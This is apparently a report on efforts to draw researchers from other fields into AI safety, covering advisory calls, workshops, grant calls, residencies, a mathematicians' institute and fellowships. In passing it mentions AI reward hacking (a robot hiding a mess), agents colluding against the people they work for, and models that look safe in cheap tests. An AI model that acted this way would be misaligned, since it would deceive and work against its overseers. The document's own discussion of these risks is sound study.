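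Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 percent of the professionals had only one. The adviser introduced the topic of catastrophic risks from AI, explained how research on those risks related to the person's expertise, and went through specific jobs, grants and ways to learn more. The adviser commented on any plans the person already had. Arkose could then introduce the person to one of 41 experts who had agreed to help. It also offered to check later whether people had met the goals they set for themselves, and 114 people accepted.

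The emails reached people outside the field. Arkose judged that 46 percent of those who came through them had known nothing about AI safety before the call, and that another 25 percent had heard only vague arguments. If those shares held to the end, about 80 people first learned of the subject from Arkose, and about 45 more got their first proper account of it there. The advisers made points similar to those Hobbhahn had found to work. Brook's team tended to stress that AI safety was a serious field, with papers at top conferences and research funding, and it told professors about grants that were open at the time.

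### How many of the 311 benefited

Arkose reported that 78 percent of the professionals who gave feedback immediately after their call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent of the 311 professionals it spoke to gave feedback, so about 126 people, or 41 percent of the total, reported a speed-up. About 36 reported none, and 149 gave no feedback.

The true share could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the 149 people who did not respond benefited, to 88 percent, if all of them did. People who found a call useless are probably less likely to fill in a form about it. If the nonrespondents benefited half as often as the respondents, another 58 people benefited beyond the 126 who said they did, which brings the share to 59 percent. This is a guess, but a more reasonable one than assuming that 78 percent of everybody benefited.

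The answers were also predictions, given just after half an hour with a helpful stranger. Arkose asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement, according to an earlier update. After 223 calls, 115 people had given feedback. The most common estimate was modest, with 42 people expecting to get involved one to three months earlier than otherwise. Three reported a significant change of direction.

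There is much less evidence of what people went on to do. At that stage Arkose had 12 replies to a form it sent six months after a call. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Many of the 223 calls were too recent for the form, but the people who replied were probably those with something to report. The introductions to experts went better. Of 14 people who gave feedback six weeks after one, nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine found it valuable or extremely valuable. Arkose later published a graph of the six-month answers, but it kept individual successes private to protect the people involved.

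Even complete answers would not show what these professionals would have done without Arkose. Many of the 132 who came by other routes had already learned about the field through 80,000 Hours or the MATS fellowship, so some of them might have found the same job or grant a few weeks later. Arkose could have tested this by giving half of the people who asked for a call an immediate one, and the others a reading list and a call a year later. With about 155 people in each half and most answering a follow-up, it would have had a good chance of detecting whether calls raised the share who started safety research from, say, 12 to 25 percent. The delay would have lost Arkose some goodwill, since a busy professor who has agreed to talk may not agree again.

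### Why Arkose closed

Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and several minor ones. The funders gave little explanation for their decisions, and often none. In a last appeal for $200,000 to cover another year, Arkose wrote that several funders had said it fell just short of their bar. It preferred to close rather than rebuild around guesses about what funders wanted.

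When a reader asked why the good feedback had not persuaded funders, Arkose guessed that they may have worried about approaching such senior people, because a poor call could make someone less interested in AI safety. It expected that other factors were involved too. The worry has some basis. An annoyed professor can discourage students for years, and two or three of the 28 researchers in Gates and Burns's survey ended it annoyed, about as many as ended it highly interested. Arkose also acknowledged that a few people had found its calls actively unhelpful.

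In an earlier funding request, Arkose reported that the response rate to its emails had dropped from 2.9 to 1.7 percent after it changed directors. It attributed the drop partly to having written to the most promising people first and partly to time zones, since Brook worked on British time and many researchers were in the United States. It also listed ways its model might fail. The supply of suitable mid-career researchers might be too small, changing someone's career direction in a single call might be too hard, and the field might be short only of highly talented researchers, in which case ordinary applicants would not help much.

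Cost may also have mattered. Arkose quoted about $1,000 per call, based on spending $25,000 a month and holding 300 calls a year. But it averaged about 17 calls a month, which at the same spending comes to nearly $1,500 per call, or about $3,600 for each person who reported a speed-up. Two extra months of an experienced researcher's work are worth far more than that if the researcher ends up in the field. If "involvement" means reading some papers two months sooner, the speed-up isn't worth that much. Arkose's published data can't distinguish these cases, so funders had reason to hesitate when comparing it with a fellowship, which can name the people it trained and where they went. Unfortunately, few funders explained their decisions, so the next person who tries this will also have to guess at their reasons.

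### Workshops for established researchers

Leading researchers can show that alignment is respectable just by inviting someone to an event, whereas a non-profit phoning that person has to make the case. In February 2023 researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University brought 80 prominent ML researchers to San Francisco for two days. According to *Alignment workshop talks*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened with a talk on confronting the possibility of AGI, and the programme ranged from very concrete to highly speculative. FAR.AI has since made the Alignment Workshop a regular series, usually held just before or alongside a big ML conference so that many of the people it wants to reach are already in town.

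The second Alignment Workshop, held in New Orleans in December 2023, had 149 attendees, and more than 500 guests came to an evening party (*NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). Over 150 people attended the Singapore workshop in April 2025 (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). More than 300 attended the San Diego workshop that December, the largest up to that point, and Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, described an "explosion of interest" since the first workshop. In 2026, the London workshop in March had more than 200 participants (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026), and the Seoul workshop in July had nearly 200 (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

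Recent programmes have offered much of what the 28 researchers asked for in 2022, because many speakers are ML researchers with results to show. In Seoul, Noam Brown of OpenAI explained why one test score can hide a large improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor scored 79, but the older model took longer to think, and the true gap was much wider. A model could therefore look harmless in a cheap safety test but be dangerous once somebody pays for it to think longer. In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told theorists that their work has most influence when it addresses what practitioners care about, makes testable predictions and takes computing costs into account. The organisers have also invited critics, such as Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, who compared research on scheming AI with the old ape-language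 experiments.

*My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer's blog post about a workshop in London, ranks the conversations above the talks. In two days of one-to-one meetings with people who had thought about the problems for longer, the newcomer quickly learned a good deal, including how hard it is to set up an experiment clean enough to support a causal claim. The newcomer found the community more approachable than expected, and thought the selective entry, shared meals and discussion groups helped.

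*What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) describes the series as a way to teach ML researchers about current safety research and help them find collaborators. FAR.AI publishes attendance figures, recordings and praise, but apparently no survey of what participants did afterwards. Two of the three people whose praise appears on *Past Events* are Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who now works on AI safety. Their praise can show that a workshop is useful to alignment researchers, but not that it brings in new people. Growing attendance doesn't show that either, because the field grew over the same period and the newer workshops also admit policymakers.

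Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) does report a result from a small workshop in another discipline. After three days on law and AI safety, a group of the 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers who attended founded a consortium of legal academics interested in the subject. FAR.AI could easily look for similar effects among technical researchers. It selects its participants, so it presumably has a list of people it nearly invited, and it could compare what they have published since with what the last few people it accepted have published.

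## Can alignment problems be put in terms other fields recognise?

The researchers who told Gates they might work on alignment wanted, among other things, a specific question. Some funders and institutes have built a method around that request. Instead of arguing about how dangerous AI is, they describe an alignment problem in another discipline's terms, show specialists in that discipline that their tools apply, and pay for the work. The method depends on a description that the specialists recognise and that is still about AI.

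### Supervision as a problem in complexity theory

Scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of an AI that outperforms all of them, can be translated into complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Put informally, the problem gives complexity theorists nothing to prove. But since the 1980s they have studied how a "verifier" with little computing time can use help from a "prover" that has unlimited computing power and may lie. If the human supervisor is the verifier and the AI is the prover, the question becomes which problems the verifier can solve correctly with the prover's help.

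Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put an alignment problem in terms other fields recognise when they proposed debate between two AIs in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose an AI claims that a list of 1,048,576 numbers adds up to T, and the judge has no time to add them. She asks it for the totals of the first and second halves and checks that these add up to T. If T is wrong, at least one of the two totals must be wrong. The second AI, which is rewarded for exposing errors, points to a wrong half, and the first AI has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge looks up. She has done 20 additions instead of about a million, and she catches any false total as long as the second AI finds the errors. If the first AI is honest, all its totals are correct and the second AI has no errors to find.

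Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. They assumed a judge who works in polynomial time, so her work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. She can settle problems in the class NP if one AI gives her a proof to check. A debate between two AIs that both play perfectly lets her settle problems in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger.

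A complexity theorist can work on debate between AIs without holding any opinion about superintelligence, but the translation into complexity theory leaves some things out. A plan for a new drug trial doesn't split neatly into halves the way a list of numbers does. One AI may also suspect an error in the other's argument without being able to find it, a problem that prover-estimator debate addresses.

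### What MIRI asked of mathematicians

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried something similar earlier. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post, recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI said alignment looked like a programming problem but was more mathematical, and tried to break the problem into pieces mathematicians would enjoy.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey the mathematician Lionel Levine wrote to recruit his colleagues, describes one piece of earlier work on cooperation between AI systems. The work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself,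 but it would then defect against an equivalent program formatted differently. FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove something about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. The notation □φ means that a proof of φ exists. Löb proved that if the axioms imply □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true"), they also imply φ. In this case, φ is "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this about the two programs, so they imply □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem they also imply φ, so both FairBots cooperate. A defector cannot exploit FairBot, provided that the axioms prove only true things about what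 the programs do.

Six people, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, published this result, so it is weak evidence that MIRI's appeal reached outsiders. The result is also only indirectly relevant to AI. Agents that trade with each other might one day be able to inspect each other's code, and Levine warns that such agents could also collude against the people they work for. But today's agents are trained networks, and nobody can prove much about how they will behave.

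According to the same commenter, MIRI mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. It has since turned to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. A working mathematician in the discussion thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard. MIRI had picked questions that sounded mathematical before anyone had fully formalised them. Some concern what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and philosophers would have to say what that means before a mathematician could prove anything.

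### Problems for ML researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, was written for ML researchers. It described five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to (side effects). It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It might not know which objects to throw away when it can't keep asking its owner (scalable oversight), try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift). For each problem, the paper suggested experiments that researchers could run with the methods of the time.

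Researchers have cited the paper thousands of times, and much of its vocabulary is now standard. It is harder to say whether it changed what anyone worked on. Many ML researchers were already studying distributional shift, and they could cite the paper and continue as before. The ranking in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review, with noisy data at the top and systems that resist correction at the bottom, is what one would expect if people took up the problems closest to their existing work.

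OpenAI made a more direct appeal in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its new Superalignment team, described aligning superintelligent AI as fundamentally an ML problem and invited successful ML researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch. That December, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million for universities, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

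The team translated scalable oversight again, this time into an experiment that any ML lab could copy. Collin Burns and colleagues had a small model label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The small model represented the human supervisor and the strong one a future AI. The strong model did better than the small model but not as well as it did when trained on correct labels, and many people could see at once how to improve on that result.

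In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become less of a priority than products. People who had answered the call by joining OpenAI now worked at a company with other priorities, while academics with grants could carry on in their own labs. OpenAI apparently never published how many grant recipients were new to alignment, which one would need to know to judge the grants as outreach.

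### Calls to particular disciplines

The UK's AI Security Institute went beyond ML with the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Its research agenda sorts open questions by discipline, so cryptographers, game theorists, learning theorists and cognitive scientists can find the ones in their own field. Applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million, and Amazon also offered computing power. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the first awards had gone to 60 projects in eight countries.

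CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research funder and one of the partners, puts one alignment problem in terms statisticians recognise. Evaluators struggle to measure very rare failures, such as an unusual jailbreak. If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At a billion prompts a day, that still allows about 300,000 failures a day. Other fields have standard tools for rare events, but evaluators of language models seldom use them. CIFAR is funding the statistician Bei Jiang to apply these tools to language models.

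Calling for proposals by discipline doesn't guarantee that the grants will go to newcomers. The AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier labs, asked for proposals in biosecurity, cybersecurity and two AI topics. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who together received more than $5 million. They include a Caltech project on detecting engineered proteins and Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, which was already working on AI safety. A funder who wants the best project will often choose an insider, because insiders know which questions are open.

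Cryptographers have begun to put alignment problems in their own field's terms. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. The founders argue from the history of encryption. People used to invent ciphers, watch others break them, and patch them. Then researchers defined exactly what a secure cipher was and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions, and some of these have withstood decades of attack. RESI's founders want to do the same for AI. Its first topics may include verification and delegation, the study of how to trust a computation that somebody else has done, which is close to scalable oversight.

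Cryptographers, however, could say precisely what they wanted, such as keeping a message secret, and that advantage may not carry over to alignment. Much of alignment is hard because nobody can write down what people want from a capable agent. RESI's founders reply that security also looked vague until someone defined it, that definitions and mechanisms develop together, and that proving something impossible would also be useful. They may well succeed with some parts of the problem, such as whether an agent has stayed within its permissions, long before anyone can define good behaviour.

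### How much money changes a scientist's direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, measures how much money it takes to get researchers to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health fund most projects through open competitions but set aside some money for topics they choose. Myers compared the topics of these targeted calls with biomedical scientists' earlier work to see how much money it took to draw them a given distance from it. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of expected funding. He also found that targeted calls may still be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists tended to pursue them.

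"Expected" matters here because an applicant may get nothing. If the Alignment Project had spent its whole £27 million on the first 60 projects, the average award would be £450,000. Suppose an applicant has a one in ten chance of getting it. Her expected funding is £45,000, which she has to weigh against the weeks spent on the proposal and any harm the move does to her publication record. A complexity theorist who can start on debate next week may think applying is worthwhile, but a number theorist who needs a year to learn the background almost certainly won't.

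This is why the translation and the money belong together. The money compensates researchers for moving away from their current work, and a good translation reduces how far they have to move. It also means that calls for proposals will mostly attract people whose work is already close to the problem. Some of them will keep their present project and describe it in the language of the call, as several of the academics Hobbhahn talked to did without being paid to. Reviewers who know the discipline can catch some of this, but a proposal on a genuine alignment problem and one on an old problem with a new first paragraph may look much alike to a funder.

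Biomedical scientists who depend on NIH grants may also respond differently to funding than other researchers do. A pure mathematician needs less research money than a biologist with a laboratory, so a grant probably tempts her less. She may care more about time away from teaching or whether her colleagues respect the work.

### Paying senior people to switch

Frontier labs can also bring in people from other fields instead of funding projects in their departments. Applications for the latest round of the Anthropic Residency closed on 22 November 2026. Anthropic wanted people who had led ambitious technical work and hoped to move full time into making AI safe and beneficial, such as professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and engineers at staff level, a senior grade in technology companies. Applicants needed no background in ML. Residents stay for six weeks, three months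 or six months, and Anthropic pays them at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, which comes to between $40,000 and $58,000 for six weeks, or up to $250,000 for six months.

Each resident gets a mentor, a computing budget, access to frontier models and time for study. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco but allows remote placements, especially short ones. Most of its permanent research jobs require a move to San Francisco, so a professor with a family elsewhere can try the work more easily than she can stay in it. Anthropic aims for every resident to be able to continue in AI research full time, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

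Anthropic gives two reasons for the round. Many of its senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. It also argues that as models take over more of the execution, the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more, and senior people in quantitative fields often already have that ability. The second claim is more interesting, because research taste is the skill newcomers find hardest to acquire. But Hill and colleagues' pivot penalty casts some doubt on this claim, because the penalty applies to senior scientists too, and some of their judgement may be tied to the field where they formed it.

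The Residency's design seems to allow for this, because Anthropic's own researchers outline the problems and match them to residents. Anthropic also points to the quick results of its fellowship for new researchers, which include the testing tool Petri. Those results show that people can learn fast with a mentor and a well-chosen problem, but not that a professor's sense of what matters in physics will help her choose problems in alignment. The Residency round is too new to have results.

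Earlier residencies recruited from the same disciplines for a different purpose. In April 2022, OpenAI began a six-month salaried residency for people who were not working on AI. Its research track sought people with achievements in fields such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience, and aimed to prepare them for jobs in AI research generally. Over three years, OpenAI's earlier programmes of this kind had produced more than 20 full-time staff, or one in six of its technical employees. One former participant was returning to join the alignment team, another managed a team working on multimodal models, and a third was an engineer in applied AI. Anthropic's *Resident* advertised an older programme that likewise offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months to become ML researchers, though it also asked them to care about AI safety.

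Anthropic still recruits scientists for both purposes. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month posts for people with doctorates in mathematics, physics, engineering and the life sciences, and for philosophers, economists and legal scholars. Fellows build datasets and tests that help Claude reason better in their fields. The pay is equivalent to between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, about the same as the Residency's. A physicist looking for a way into AI in October 2026 could apply to either, but the fellowship matched her expertise more directly, since she would be making Claude better at physics.

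### Why top mathematicians stayed away

In June 2022 a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had tried to persuade Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, or others of his standing to work on alignment. That month, in his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that paying eminent people from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they would not know where the difficulties were, and neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

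In late 2025 the University of Sydney hosted a six-week programme on AI safety. Many mathematicians wanted to contribute to the subject but had no clear way in, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. A primary aim of the programme, according to University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025), was to work with experts in AI development to find guiding questions for mathematicians. MIRI had started trying to write such questions more than ten years earlier. Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* now advertises two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety, which a young mathematician can take without leaving an academic career.

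Levine's survey is the most thorough attempt to state alignment problems in other fields' terms. He assigns cooperation between AIs to logicians and game theorists, the definition of goals and beliefs to probabilists, the concepts inside a model to algebraists, and the effects of training to specialists in analysis and geometry. Each section ends with an open problem for someone with no experience of AI safety. One is to find how many symbols the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might need if the proof of its hypothesis has k symbols. An answer would help determine how long two FairBots have to search for proofs before they cooperate, and a logician could start by programming two simple agents and tabulating the results.

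Levine also keeps a public collection of such problems, much of it written by AI. He reports in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, in eight research agendas, while he was working on the survey. Problems in mathematical language are therefore no longer scarce, but a newcomer still can't easily tell which ones would make a real AI system safer if solved.

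The appeal of a neat problem could even be a danger. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an essay, apparently by the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who thinks that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical" and that his colleagues cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". Recruiters who turn alignment into puzzles rely on this habit, and may end up with mathematicians who solve the most enticing problems without asking whether they are important. Levine partly guards against that by describing the danger in his introduction and asking readers which theorems deserve the effort.

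### Tsimerman and the mathematicians' institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, watched AI for years to see whether it would become as serious as some researchers claimed, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026). Then he began to use it and saw it solve problems he might have worked on himself. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could kill most or all people. On 23 July 2026, just after receiving the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. BetaKit reports that he thought a lab was the best place for him to work on the problem.

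He was also using his publicity to bring others in. "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can," he said the next day in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Part of his case is that AI will very soon be better than professional mathematicians at what they do now. But the reporter talked to more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where he received the medal, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near term. Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal that week, expected AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. Mathematicians who agree with Deng have less reason to leave, and an appeal based on the end of their profession won't persuade them.

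By September Tsimerman had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jackson writes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman did this instead of taking the OpenAI job, but Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. Starting in January 2027, the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the people who develop the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million, and MAISI is looking for other donors.

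In Qubit's account, Tsimerman describes current safety practice as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and stopping there if it stays good for long enough. He would prefer strict tests in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until some condition holds, though he admits this is much easier to say than to do. He also argues to other mathematicians that their temperament suits the problem. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on questions whose answers they don't know. He made his case for rigour to general readers in TIME with *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026).

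A semester suits professors, who can take leave and return to a permanent job. It also lowers the barrier to switching that Myers measured, since nobody has to give up a field to try another. MAISI intends to publish quickly through lecture notes and blogs, skipping peer review when necessary, and Tsimerman says it isn't interested in credit. That is easy for people with tenure but unattractive to a postdoc who needs papers to find a job. RESI's founders, who also value sharing over being first, have promised to support their junior researchers' credit and careers.

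### A pitch at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley with eight employees, is one of the few places where theorists already do this work full time. In autumn 2026 a New York Times reporter watched one of them, the physicist Mike Winer, present the work to visiting mathematicians from the university, according to a retelling of the report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The center wants to study the numbers inside a model to calculate the probability that it will do something disastrous that no test would catch. Its starting point is that if a coin lands on the same side 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. Bei Jiang uses statistics to work on the same problem from outside the model.

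Winer filled a whiteboard with equations and asked whether they made sense. The visitors said nothing. He then told them that AI was advancing much faster than he had expected and might be heading for catastrophe. He put the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50 percent, the chance that most people die as a result at 22 percent, and the chance that his center helps to prevent it at 1 percent. He thought pursuing that 1 percent chance was worth more than almost anything else they could do.

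The visitors' silence shows that mathematicians can find mathematics unfamiliar, because they specialise as narrowly as anyone. The danger was not decisive either. Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics, had spent weeks reading proofs by OpenAI's models, some on problems he had worked on himself. He replied that he ought to start a post that could become permanent, and wondered what universities would look like in a few years. Winer himself had given up a career in theoretical physics in 2024, after months of distress about being outdone by machines and after a phone call to a childhood friend who already worked at the center.

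### The medallists' declaration

AI companies are alarming mathematicians and also hiring them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) reports that leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in early August to discuss what would be left for them if AI overtook them. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, by an academic mathematician, says that colleagues who have run leading research groups for decades are moving to OpenAI without having thought about existential risk for five minutes. Through conversations, the writer had persuaded about 20 close contacts to put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent. But recruiting any of them to alignment was a "stretch goal", and the writer thought it would be much easier to persuade a mathematician not to join a lab than to find her alignment work.

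Twenty-five Fields medallists published a declaration on 11 September 2026 against AI companies' conduct in mathematics. Tao (2026) posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories object that the companies use famous problems as benchmarks. They say the companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to the people whose ideas the solutions build on, and leave mathematicians to do the work of understanding them. The signatories see solving a problem as a means to understanding, and think a flood of true-or-false answers could damage the field. Deng and Tao signed, but Tsimerman is not on the list.

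The signatories say that the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned", and see this as part of a broader problem for other professions and for society. Alignment researchers use the word in a different sense. The signatories object to what the developers intend, so a perfectly obedient model that solved famous problems on a company's orders would do all the harm they describe. They don't mention extinction in their declaration or ask anyone to work on AI safety. But the declaration does mean that many of the mathematicians recruiters most want to reach now distrust the companies with the best-paid safety jobs, and may find an independent institute easier to join. RESI describes itself as independent. MAISI has no parent company either, but Tsimerman has said that it will work with OpenAI.

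## What do courses, career advice and fellowships achieve?

MAISI's professors will be few compared with the people who enter the field through the courses and fellowships that non-profits and labs have built over the past five years. The usual route starts with a podcast or student group, followed by an introductory course, technical training, a short research project and a fellowship. Each stage removes a different obstacle, but many people skip some of them, and no single organisation runs the whole route.

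### From a podcast to a first course

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice, reaches people through its podcast, its job board and now an AI adviser. Users describe their background to the adviser, which suggests roles and projects and helps them stick to their plans. Student groups do similar work at universities. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge.

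Through these first contacts, people learn that the field may have a place for them and how hard it is to get in. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, a December 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez reports that her colleagues who advise career changers often see people drop out once they realise how much work a switch takes. The people who reach the later stages are therefore the ones who were keenest to begin with, which makes it hard to measure what those stages achieve.

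BlueDot Impact's courses are for people who have heard of AI safety but don't know what the work involves. Its starting course, on AGI strategy, is open to people of any background. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* advertises a 30-hour course for ML researchers, software engineers and policy professionals. BlueDot schedules the discussion groups around participants' free time, so an engineer can take the course without leaving her job. Participants need only a basic idea of how developers train language models, and BlueDot has a two-hour course for people who lack that. The courses appear on Larkin's map of programmes, which includes only those that are free, cover participants' costs or pay them.

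BlueDot taught 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, and has trained more than 10,000 in total. It says that hundreds of them work on making AI go well, which could mean anything from 2 to 10 percent. Even 2 percent might be a good result for a 30-hour course, since many people presumably took it out of curiosity and many finished it only this year. But BlueDot's figure doesn't show how many of those hundreds were already on their way into the field.

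### Learning the technical skills

The next obstacle is a lack of relevant skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programmers the parts of ML that safety research uses. The course lasts up to five weeks in London, and ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals. Applicants should be good at Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Participants work in pairs. They build a small language model from scratch, study its inner workings, train agents by reinforcement learning, write tests for language models, and finish with a project of their own.

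ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, in May and June 2026, up from about 370 for the seventh. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. They rated their own skill out of 10 before and after:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Testing language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |

Self-ratings reflect confidence as well as ability. ARENA asked participants afterwards whether they had judged their starting level correctly. Most thought they had, though a good number said they had underestimated themselves.

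Participants also estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, so the course saved them four or five weeks, assuming they would have finished. One participant told ARENA that the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* supports this with estimates from TARA, a part-time course that teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays. On average, 19 TARA participants put their chance of completing the curriculum alone at 42 percent. ARENA publishes its materials for free, so its participants mostly lacked a reason to work through them every day.

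At the end of ARENA's course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. ARENA points out that all six had their offers before the course began, so these jobs are not evidence that the course helped people get hired. Six others were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came directly from being at ARENA.

ML4Good runs nine-day residential courses, each for about 20 people, in technical subjects or governance. It looks for applicants who have already taken a BlueDot course, attended a university group's events or done something similar, and it asks participants to pay for their own travel.

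### Short projects and what they are about

Newcomers who can do the work still have nothing to show an employer. Short projects give them something to show, and let them find out whether they like research before they give up a salary. The shortest are hackathons, such as the one on aligning swarms of AI agents that Apart, a research organisation, held over a weekend in November 2026. AI Safety Camp forms teams around a project. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs each newcomer with a mentor for three months of part-time, remote work.

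SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, which it called the largest round that any AI safety fellowship had run. Garg compares fellowship projects to bets, because senior researchers are choosing what the next researchers should learn to do. SPAR counted its projects by topic:

| Topic | Projects in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 |
| Policy and governance | about 45 |
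| Security | about 21 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 |
| Biosecurity | 11 |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 |
| AI welfare | 6 |

Control here means limiting the damage a model could do if it turned out to be misaligned. The counts add up to 166, so SPAR probably put some projects under more than one topic. Most of the technical projects involve testing, attacking or looking inside existing models, which suits engineers, security specialists and neuroscientists. The list has no heading for mathematical theory, so a complexity theorist would do better to look at MATS, the best-known fellowship. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks, including theory, security, governance and a new one for people who want to found organisations.

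### Fellowships

Few people can do research full time without an income and enough computing power, and a fellowship provides both. MATS lasts 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and about three quarters of its fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. It pays fellows $6,400 a month in the winter 2027 round, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026, and allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing.

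The frontier labs also run fellowships. Anthropic paid its fellows in the United States $3,850 a week in May 2026, or about $67,000 over four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. OpenAI's fellows work until February 2027 and should each produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

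| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Technical and policy people, with or without ML experience |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | Engineers and researchers from quantitative fields |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | A monthly stipend | Outsiders from computer science, security, social science and related fields |
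| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | People moving into full-time safety work or founding organisations |
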